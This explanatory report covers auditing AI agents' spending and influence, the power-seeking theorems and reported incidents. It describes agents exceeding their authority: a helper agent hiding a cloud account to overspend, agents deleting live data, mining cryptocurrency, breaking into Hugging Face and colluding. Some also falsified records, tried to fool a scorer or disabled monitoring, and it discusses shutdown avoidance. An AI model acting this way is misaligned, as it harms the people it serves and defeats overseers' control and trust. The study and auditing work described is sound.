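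Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued 6,763 studies linked to the novel drugs that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2024. The number of studies supporting each approval was already falling over that period, and from 2017 the most common number was one. Industry sponsored a growing share of the studies, and on average companies and researchers took longer than the one year the law allows to post their results.

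The most common number of linked studies per drug can be misleading. The FDA's drug centre approved about 420 novel drugs in those nine years, with an average of about 16 linked studies each, so some drugs must have had dozens. One large study can also be more informative than two small ones. Kaplan accepts that relying on fewer studies may get new treatments to patients sooner, but worries that it weakens the evidence on both safety and effectiveness.

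## How audits check spending and influence against a stated budget

Merrell got MER/29 past the FDA by falsifying its test results, and the officials had no other results to compare them with. Financial auditors face the same problem, since the people they check also write the accounts. They mainly solve it by collecting the same figures from somebody else.

Suppose the migration has finished and the planner reports that it spent $176,000, within the $200,000 limit. The hospital's auditor, who had no part in approving the plan, has to find out whether the planner spent more than it reported.

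### Auditing the migration

Money and computing time are easier to audit than most things because both come in countable units and every transfer involves two parties. A payment leaves one account and enters another, and a cloud company meters the computing time it sells because it charges by the hour. The planner may be able to change its own ledger, but not the cloud company's.

The auditor starts with the declared budget, which the plan should break down by category. If the plan gives only a total, the planner could save money on the contractor and spend it on something nobody approved. The auditor then asks each supplier directly for its own record of what it sold to the hospital, because a statement that comes through the planner is only as reliable as the planner. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study of 2,402 cases in which people defrauded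 their employers, gives some idea of the risk. The fraudsters created false paper documents in 39% of cases and false electronic ones in 28%, and they made no attempt at concealment in only 11%.

The next step is reconciliation, which means comparing the two sets of figures line by line.

| Category | Declared in the plan | Planner's ledger | Suppliers' records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer servers | $70,000 | $68,000 | $100,000 |
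| Contractor | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Storage | $30,000 | $29,000 | $29,000 |
| Staff overtime | $20,000 | $19,000 | $19,000 |
| Total | $180,000 | $176,000 | $208,000 |

The extra $32,000 is on a second cloud account, which one of the planner's helper agents opened in the hospital's name to rent another 80 hours of server time at $400 an hour. The cloud company sends its first bill after 30 days, so the hospital's payment system hasn't yet received a charge it could refuse, and the bank statement matches the planner's ledger. The migration is $8,000 over its spending limit.

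The auditor will find the unlisted account only if he asks the cloud company for every account in the hospital's name. If he asks it to confirm the balance of the account on the planner's list, it will correctly answer $68,000. For this reason, auditors trace ledger entries to suppliers' records to catch payments that the planner invented or inflated, and trace suppliers' records back to the ledger to catch spending that the planner left out.

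If the helper opened the account under another name, even that question won't reveal it. The auditor can still compare the work done with the bill. Suppose one server moves a terabyte an hour and 250 terabytes have arrived at the new data centre. That took 250 server-hours, but the planner's ledger shows only 170, so either somebody else paid for the other 80 or nobody has paid for them yet.

Sampling is useful when there are too many entries to check. If one of the 400 invoices in a ledger is inflated and the auditor checks 35 at random, he has about a 9% chance of picking it. He does better by sampling dollars. He can line up all $176,000 of spending, pick a random starting point and check the invoice that contains every 5,000th dollar. That is also about 35 checks, but he is certain to examine every invoice of $5,000 or more, while a $500 invoice has a one-in-ten chance. Neither method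 could find the helper's account, however large the sample, because the ledger doesn't mention it.

The auditor also has to check what was spent by anyone the planner paid to do the work. A contractor can hire subcontractors, so the hospital needs a contract that lets the auditor see their bills too. A planner can also start a helper agent in a second, and that helper can start others. The auditor should get the list of helpers from the system that runs them, since the planner might leave some out. For each helper, he needs to know which accounts it could use, what it spent, and which budget the money came from.

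### Audit risk and reasonable assurance

Auditors can't check every transaction in a large organisation, so they plan their work with a formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves accounts containing a material error, meaning one large enough to affect the decisions of somebody relying on the accounts. Inherent risk is the chance that such an error occurs. Control risk is the chance that the organisation's own safeguards, such as the hospital's payment system, fail to stop or correct it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests then miss it.

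The auditor can only estimate the inherent risk and the control risk, but he can lower the detection risk by doing more work. Suppose he wants an audit risk of 5%, a common figure in textbooks. If he puts the inherent risk at 50% and the control risk at 40%, he can accept a detection risk of 25%. If he learns that helpers can open accounts that bypass the payment system, he should raise the control risk to 100%, and the detection risk then has to fall to 10%. If 1 entry in 100 is false, he then needs a random sample of about 229 entries instead of about 138.

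An auditor who has done this work claims "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence but not certainty. The hospital's spending limit requires more than that because it allows no exceptions. A $300 overspend breaks the limit, but most auditors would call it immaterial and wouldn't design their tests to find it.

The formula can also mislead when the same cause raises all three risks. Suppose nine planners in ten are ordinary. They overspend 10% of the time, the controls miss 20% of that overspending, and the auditor misses 5% of what remains. The tenth planner is skilled at getting round limits, and its corresponding rates are 60%, 80% and 80%. Multiplying the averages for all ten planners gives an audit risk of about 0.5%. The true risk is about 3.9%, eight times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the skilled planner.

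### How well audits work

The fraud examiners' study suggests that outside auditors find very few frauds. External audits uncovered at most about 3% of the cases, compared with 43% for tips, 15% for internal audits and 13% for management reviews. One reason is that the typical fraud cost $104,000, too little to be material in a large company's accounts. The study covers only frauds that somebody discovered and a member of the association investigated, so it can't show how many went unnoticed.

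The typical fraud had lasted 12 months when somebody found it, but the time varied with the method:

- Surveillance found frauds after a median of 6 months, and automated monitoring of transactions after 7.
- Reconciling accounts took 8 months.
- Tips, internal audits and management reviews took 12.
- External audits took 18, and in cases where the police told the organisation, the fraud had lasted 24.

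Some of these differences may exist because each method finds different kinds of fraud, but they support checking continuously rather than once a year. The hospital has a stronger reason than most employers to check continuously, because the helper's rented server costs $9,400 a day, which ACFE calculates is what a typical fraud costs in a month.

More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third from customers and vendors. The hospital would lose part of this safeguard if AI agents took over work from people, because a planner's helpers may have no reason to report it. Human fraudsters already do more damage in groups, with a median loss of $324,000 for frauds by three or more people, compared with $55,000 for one person acting alone.

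Audits vary in quality. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects a selection of audits each year and publishes the most serious deficiencies, where a firm hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. PCAOB reported such deficiencies in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The rates for the four largest firms are lower and have changed a lot. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* gives rates of 12% in 2020, 16% in 2021, 26% in both 2022 and 2023, and 20% in 2024. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports the latest rate, 8% in 2025. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%.

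It isn't clear that the big firms' audits improved in a year as much as their inspection results suggest. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that chance alone would produce such a drop in deficiency rates about once in 14,000 times. Something must have changed, but it could have been the inspections or the regulator's attitude rather than the audits. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* notes that the board and its inspection programme had mostly new people. The inspectors may be as fallible as the auditors, and nobody publishes a deficiency rate for them.

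Smaller, more specialised audits do worse. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that in 2025 the inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they examined, down from more than 75% a year earlier. They examined 103 audits by 61 firms. King & Spalding's *PCAOB Publishes Annual Report on Broker-Dealer Audits* (2026) lists revenue, journal entries and the evaluation of audit results, all basic parts of an audit, as the areas with the most deficiencies.

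The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, cautions in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that inspectors don't choose a representative sample and that a deficient audit doesn't mean the financial statements were wrong. Both points are fair. For example, an audit is deficient if the auditor forgets to ask the cloud company for a list of accounts, even if no helper opened one. But a signed report isn't enough for the hospital to assume the audit was done properly.

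### Spending mandates for AI agents

An audit finds the helper's account only after the money has gone. Payment companies have started to build the declared budget into the payment itself, so they can refuse an AI agent's purchase if it falls outside what its user authorised.

In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, with more than 60 payment and technology companies as partners. It uses "mandates", statements that the user signs cryptographically so that any later change invalidates the signature. If the user is present, she signs a cart mandate that lists the exact items and the price. If she wants the agent to buy something later, she signs an intent mandate with conditions such as a maximum price and a time limit. A third mandate shows the bank and the card network that an agent was involved. In the same month OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released the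 Agentic Commerce Protocol, in which the merchant receives a payment token instead of the user's card number. The token has a maximum amount and an expiry time, and works for only one merchant. In January 2026 Google and several partners, including Shopify and Walmart, introduced a wider standard for shopping agents that works with Google's mandates.

These schemes produce the evidence an auditor needs. The signed mandate is a declared budget that the planner can't rewrite, and the merchant and the bank each keep a record of the sale.

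Mandates would still leave the hospital with gaps. Each merchant can check its own sale against a mandate, but somebody has to add up the sales, because several agents can each stay within a mandate and together exceed the hospital's limit. A vague mandate such as "buy whatever the migration needs" also permits a great deal. And mandates cover only purchases that go through the scheme. The helper in the example opened an account and ran up a debt, so it never made a purchase that a bank could refuse.

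### Auditing lobbyists

The hospital might also want to limit how much influence the planner gains, such as over which systems it can control or which people will do what it asks. Nobody records influence the way they record spending, and the closest thing to an audit of it may be the yearly check on American lobbyists, who must tell Congress whom they work for, what they earn or spend on lobbying, and which politicians they give money to.

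GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) is the 19th of these checks by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. It used two methods. For the first, it drew a random sample of 101 quarterly reports from the 71,497 that lobbyists had filed over a year, interviewed the lobbyists and asked for documents. From this it estimated that:

- In 94% of reports, lobbyists could document their income or expenses. In about 2% of those, the documents differed from the report by $10,000 or more.
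- In 80%, they could document every person who had lobbied.
- In 22%, they may have failed to disclose that a lobbyist used to hold a senior government job or work for Congress.

The results barely change from year to year. The first figure was 93% in the previous audit, and GAO had found two years earlier that 23% of reports left out former government jobs.

For the second method, GAO compared 160 reports of political contributions with the Federal Election Commission's database, which is based on what recipients declare. It estimated that 7% of reports omitted at least one contribution. This check reconciles records from two separate sources, so it is stronger than the test of income, in which the lobbyist supplies both the report and the documents. Lobbyists corrected all 14 faulty contribution reports in the sample after GAO pointed them out, though one correction was incomplete.

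The law doesn't require GAO to look for people who lobby without registering, or to check whether the reports cover all the lobbying that took place. So the audit, like sampling from the planner's ledger, can miss lobbying that was never reported. The legal definition of a lobbyist also excludes anyone who spends less than 20% of their time for a client on lobbying over three months, though that person can be very influential in the rest of that time. Officials also enforce the rules gently. They received 12,391 referrals for missing reports covering 2016 to 2025. Less than half of these had led to a filed report by December 2025, and officials reported no civil or criminal action in 2025.

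Even a perfect disclosure system would measure what lobbyists spend on seeking influence, not how much influence they gain. A $5,000 contribution might change a vote or change nothing, and as with the pumps' dose tables, we can't tell which from a single run.

### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

Alexander Turner, who proposed attainable utility preservation, also helped define power formally. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) defines it as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

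Their setting is a Markov decision process, a model with a finite number of states in which an agent's action determines the probabilities of the next state. A goal is a reward function R, which gives each state a score. V*(s) is the most total reward that an agent starting in state s could expect under that goal, with each later step counting for less by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The power of state s is

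POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where E is the average over all the goals under consideration. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor in front keeps the figure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A planner that is switched off stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average reward of a single state. A planner that can move to any of n machines in one step and stay there will choose the best one, and the best of n random numbers averages n / (n + 1). Its power is 0.75 with three machines and 0.90 with nine.

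Power is also hard for the hospital to audit. A planner that has 9 machines and takes over 90 more raises its power figure by only 0.09, to 0.99. The figure also depends on which goals the auditor averages over. If the only goal on the list is being switched off, the off state has the most power. The auditor would also need to model every state the planner could reach, and limits were supposed to make that kind of prediction unnecessary.

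### The power-seeking theorem

Turner and his co-authors use this definition to prove that, in certain environments, seeking power is optimal for most goals. Suppose the planner must choose between being switched off and running forever on machine A, B or C, and can reach all four states equally quickly. Four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways. The off state gets the highest reward in 6 of them and one of the machines does in the other 18, so staying on is optimal in three quarters of the cases.

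The general proof pairs up reward functions. If a reward function makes switching off the best choice, swapping the off state's reward with machine A's produces one that makes staying on best. Each goal that favours the off state therefore has its own partner that favours staying on, so at least as many goals favour staying on. The same argument works whenever one set of options contains a copy of another. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents that maximise their average reward will tend to avoid shutdown, just as most goals in Pac-Man require staying alive.

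Keeping options open isn't always bad. By the same theory, an optimal robot in a room with a vase will tend not to break it at once, because a broken vase leaves the robot fewer options.

The proof assumes that the model has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which one it is in, and that it acts perfectly for its goal. The larger set of options must also contain an exact copy of the smaller one. "Most goals" means most ways of rearranging the rewards, each counted equally, although the designers of a real system will try to choose a good goal. The theorem does not directly cover taking resources from people, and the paper only conjectures that agents will accumulate resources at others' expense.

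Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) relaxes one of these assumptions by no longer requiring the agent to be optimal. The result covers many ways of making decisions, provided that changing a setting, such as the goal, can redirect the agent from one outcome to another.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) raises three objections to using the theorem as evidence that AI systems will disempower humanity. The first is that the theorem concerns avoiding shutdown, which falls far short of seizing control of the world. An agent that wants to keep its options open might even prefer to leave people alone, because they provide some of those options.

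His second objection is a thought experiment that replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that going there is better for most goals. If agents would behave this way, people could remove the danger by building a Dreamland. If they wouldn't, because a sensible agent would value all those states about equally, then we can learn little about shutdown by counting states either.

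The third objection is the most damaging for anyone who wants a forecast. Rearranging an agent's rewards shows what it would do if it had different goals, but doesn't show what it will do with its actual goals. Learning anything about real systems requires knowing which goals training tends to produce, and the theorem treats all rearrangements alike.

Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He thinks the theorems make specific assumptions about agents' goals and the decisions they face, and he proposes other definitions of power under which power is still useful for many goals. But he expects such results to predict behaviour better when an agent has a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power. Turner himself has argued that trained systems don't necessarily try to maximise the reward they were trained on. *The Veto Variable* (2026),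 which defends the power-seeking results, cites this as a general caution against applying theorems about optimal agents to trained ones, and calls it an open question whether today's leading models treat shutdown as a loss.

The theorem gives the hospital's auditor, at most, a reason not to set the inherent risk at zero. A planner might collect administrator rights without ill will, because they help with most tasks. How likely that is depends on the planner, and the auditor can find out only by checking what it has collected.

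### What an auditor can count instead

Since the auditor can't measure influence, he can count things that usually come with it, before and after the migration.

| What to count | Where to find an independent record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials, such as passwords and access keys | The system that issues them | A password that a nurse typed into a chat with the planner |
| Access rights | The settings on each machine | What the rights lead to, such as a mailbox that receives password resets |
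| Commitments from people | Signed contracts and approvals | Spoken promises, and a habit of agreeing to the planner's requests |
| Copies of the planner | Lists of running programs from the hospital and its cloud companies | A copy in an account nobody knows about, or instructions left in a file for another agent |

The first two are the most like money, because the hospital issues both and can check its own list against the planner's. Suppose the plan declared six credentials and the issuing system lists nine. The auditor can ask who requested the other three, what they open and whether anyone has used them. The manager can then cancel them, though she can't recover server time that the planner has already used.

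One administrator key can give the planner more access than a hundred keys to individual printers, so counting credentials doesn't show how much each one matters. A better measure is the number of machines the planner could reach by combining all its rights, including any it would gain from those machines. The hospital can calculate this from its access settings, but the count will leave out any route the settings don't record.

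Commitments from people are the hardest to count. Suppose the planner writes a clear weekly briefing for department heads, and within six months they approve 80% of its proposals instead of 50%. The planner has gained influence, perhaps deservedly, though nobody has granted it a right or signed anything. The auditor could notice the higher approval rate but couldn't tell from it whether the planner had become more persuasive or its proposals had improved.

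### Testing whether agents acquire resources

The hospital could also find out before the migration whether its planner tends to take more than it needs. *RepliBench* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, measured whether models are able to do so. Its tasks test skills an AI system would need to copy itself and survive without human help, including getting money and computing power. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 families of tasks. On the hardest versions, it managed this for 9 of the 20.

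The models tested could rent servers from cloud companies but had trouble passing the identity checks that some services require. These checks help auditors, because a supplier that checks identities can tell the auditor who opened an account. But the models are well over a year old, and newer ones would probably do better.

*RepliBench* tells models to acquire resources, so it tests whether they can, not whether they would do so unasked. OpenAI's test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target comes closer to testing what a model would do unasked. The hospital could run its own version by leaving an administrator key that no step requires within the planner's reach when it rehearses the migration. As with the deletion step, it should count only the rehearsals in which the planner found the key.

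In a second test, the manager could rehearse the same migration twice, changing only the cap, from $200,000 to $400,000. If the planner spends $170,000 under the first cap and $330,000 under the second, she should ask what the extra money bought. It might have bought a faster migration, which she could decide to pay for. If the records arrive no sooner and the planner has twice as many servers running at the end, it has taken resources the task didn't need, even though it stayed within its cap both times.

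## Reported cases of AI agents breaking their limits

Companies that use or test AI agents have seen each of the hospital's three kinds of limit fail. Agents have deleted live data, used computing power for unapproved purposes, and broken into systems. In some cases nobody had stated the limit. In others somebody had stated it, but nothing enforced it, or people had checked it against a mistaken belief about the system, such as that a network was isolated.

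### Limits that nobody stated

In 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes. He returned from lunch to a message in which Claude reported that it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes. He recovered the files from Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. The job involved no deleting, so he had little reason to forbid it. A list of permitted actions would have protected him anyway, because an agent that may only edit one copy of the notes can't delete other files.

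The Swedish production company Mastiff had a worse backup. In October 2026 it lost the finished season of a television competition, *The Challenge*, weeks before the first broadcast. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* cites a Swedish newspaper whose sources blamed an AI agent with access to the production server. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that the broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and a failed backup, though its programme director didn't rule out AI involvement. The raw footage survived, so the season can be edited again, with months of work by hundreds of people. The deletion was reversible, but reversing it takes more work than the hospital's rule allows for restoring a record.

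*Let It Flow*, a technical report that drew wide attention in early 2026, describes unapproved resource use by ROME, an agent that researchers working with the Chinese technology company Alibaba were training. During training, Alibaba's cloud firewall repeatedly flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder, but the training records showed that the alerts coincided with the agent's own actions. The agent had used some of its graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a connection to an outside machine, and no prompt had asked for either.

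This account comes only from the agent's developers, but an intruder would hardly explain a match that recurs across several training runs. A spending cap alone might not have prevented the mining, because the processors were already in the budget. The hospital would need to limit both what the planner uses its servers for and how much they cost.

### A written limit that nothing enforced

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted that it had acted without permission and said the data couldn't be restored, but he recovered the data with Replit's rollback feature.

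The freeze existed only as an instruction, and the agent still had permission to delete the database. Replit responded by separating its agents' development databases from the live ones. The agent's mistake about the rollback also shows that a manager who asks the planner which of its steps are irreversible may get a confident wrong answer.

Having a person watch an agent is a poor substitute for removing its permission to delete data. According to Tom's Hardware, a Claude agent ran into an obstacle in April 2026 and deleted a company's entire database in nine seconds.

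### Systems that people had misunderstood

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the breaches went back to April. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* says that Anthropic, Google and Meta all traced incidents of this kind to misconfigured test environments that had been left connected to the internet. In Meta's case an outside testing firm, Irregular, made the mistake, and the model changed another company's internal systems.

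The testers' description of the system left out a route to the internet, so even a valid proof based on it would have been useless. A model told to attack practice targets may also be unable to tell real targets from simulated ones.

The agent can be mistaken too. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reported that Claude Opus 5 had wiped a developer's live database after mistaking it for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data. An agent could make this mistake while trying to follow the rule "never delete live data", so something other than the agent's own belief has to determine which data are live.

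OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, from an environment that OpenAI also considered isolated. In a follow-up statement on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said the test environment hadn't given the agents direct internet access. They could reach one internal server, which fetched software packages for them and had internet access. The agents used previously unknown flaws in that server to get online. The server resembles the hospital's nurse-call server, which connects to both the permitted network and the forbidden one.

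OpenAI knew about the server and its connection, but not about the flaws. With a cruder model, in which the server might pass on anything the agents sent it, the checker would have rejected the claim of isolation before any test began.

### What the agents at Hugging Face were trying to do

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, sent investigators to OpenAI for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness. The agents were told that any other method would count as a failure. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages.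 About 700 of those joined the attack.

Many of these agents had been given a task that nobody could complete within the rules. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) counts 198 tasks out of 898 (22%) that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during the incident. This is a practical reason to look for tasks that the rules make impossible before assigning them to an agent.

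The agents also believed that an automatic scorer would read their records to see whether they had used the permitted method. They tried to find out how to fool the scorer rather than comply, and Wijk and colleagues think this was their main reason for attacking Hugging Face. The investigators found entries that agents had falsified in at least 96 of about 1,300 records, all of them apparently small experiments. OpenAI's scorer didn't check the method, so agents that had already obtained the right answer by cheating could simply have submitted it.

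Many agents recognised that attacking another company was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. One agent stopped for that reason but continued when another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. If the hospital's rule is "no connection to the device network without approval", the specification has to name who can approve, and the system has to confirm that the approval came from them.

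The agents also pooled their computing budgets, so capping each agent's budget did not limit what they could do as a group. One agent that was running low handed its notes to a new agent on the same task that had much more of its budget left. The new agent then directed the work of hundreds of others.

OpenAI chose the period that the investigators examined, 26 June to 13 July. It could also remove non-public information from their report, though they state that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material because there was so much of it, although agents running on the same model had joined the attack. They caught the model making mistakes, and they can't rule out that it misled them.

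### How long breaches went unnoticed

A deleted file is usually noticed quickly, as in Baude's and Lemkin's cases, but forbidden contact often takes longer to notice. OpenAI's agents left their first unauthorised message for one another on 12 May, during training. In late May an internal team noticed such messages and some forbidden internet access. The staff who dealt with a server outage in early July didn't understand what the messages meant. They closed one route, rebuilt the server and let the tests resume, and the agents were soon exchanging messages again.

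The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, 68 days after the first message. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

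OpenAI had programs that monitor its agents' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It claims that its current monitor would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning of this incident, so the claim is weak evidence that the monitor would catch new kinds of breaches.

Noticing a breach doesn't necessarily stop it either. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that an agent escaped its isolated environment during a training run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. It alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. In August, OpenAI had announced that after the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity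 unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If California is right, either staff missed that target or OpenAI didn't rate this alert among the most severe.

A monitor is also useless if the agent can switch it off. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) also reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. No court has ruled on California's claims. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has found.

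### What the counts leave out

OpenAI is still searching about 50 petabytes of data for other cases, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. The company said some models had used internet access in unintended ways or lacked the right restrictions. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

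Published counts of these incidents differ. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* gives the count from a public database in Vienna, and IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives one from Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security. The largest count is in *Scoop*, a report for Axios by Mills (2026).

| What somebody counted | Number | Reported by |
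|---|---|---|
| Agent incidents since 2022, Vienna database | 30 | ITWeb |
| Public incidents, July 2025 to September 2026, Manifold | 59 | IT Brew |
| Losses of control that OpenAI had made public, according to California | 27 | IBTimes UK |
| Losses of control that OpenAI told investigators about, according to California | more than 80 | IBTimes UK |
| Organisations that OpenAI has notified | more than 100 | Reuters |
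| Cases that AI companies and security researchers are investigating | tens of thousands | Mills |

Many of the tens of thousands of incidents come from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, according to *OpenAI и Anthropic расследуют уже десятки тысяч инцидентов с поведением ИИ-моделей* (2026), a Russian summary of the Axios report. Companies carry out hundreds of thousands of such runs. With its usual safeguards off, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its isolated environment or change its settings in 1.5% of runs, and Anthropic rated every case as minor. At that rate, the same model would produce 30 incidents in 2,000 runs and 3,000 in 200,000.

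Nobody publishes the number of runs that agents make outside the laboratory. If one planner caused five reported breaches in 500 migrations and another caused five in 50,000, their breach rates would be 1% and 0.01%, but the news reports would look the same. Even the Hugging Face investigation doesn't include a count of agents that stayed within their limits. Tens of thousands of agents never joined the message board, but they may still have broken the rules, since the same server held millions of other entries that mostly seemed related to cheating on the test.

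No count includes breaches that nobody noticed. Deletions are probably overrepresented because the people affected find out, while a website's owner may never learn that an agent read something private.

The reported delays are also hard to interpret. In Manifold's list, companies took a median of 70 days from an agent's first harmful action to disclose the incident. That is probably too low, because the list leaves out incidents that companies haven't disclosed yet. The figure also depends on what counts as the first harmful action. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack 10 days after the break-in, but 70 days after the agents' first unauthorised message.

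Only 24% of the incidents on Manifold's list have a full explanation of the cause. The cases that can be sorted by cause are therefore mostly those that companies or victims chose to explain, and they can't show which kind of failure is most common.
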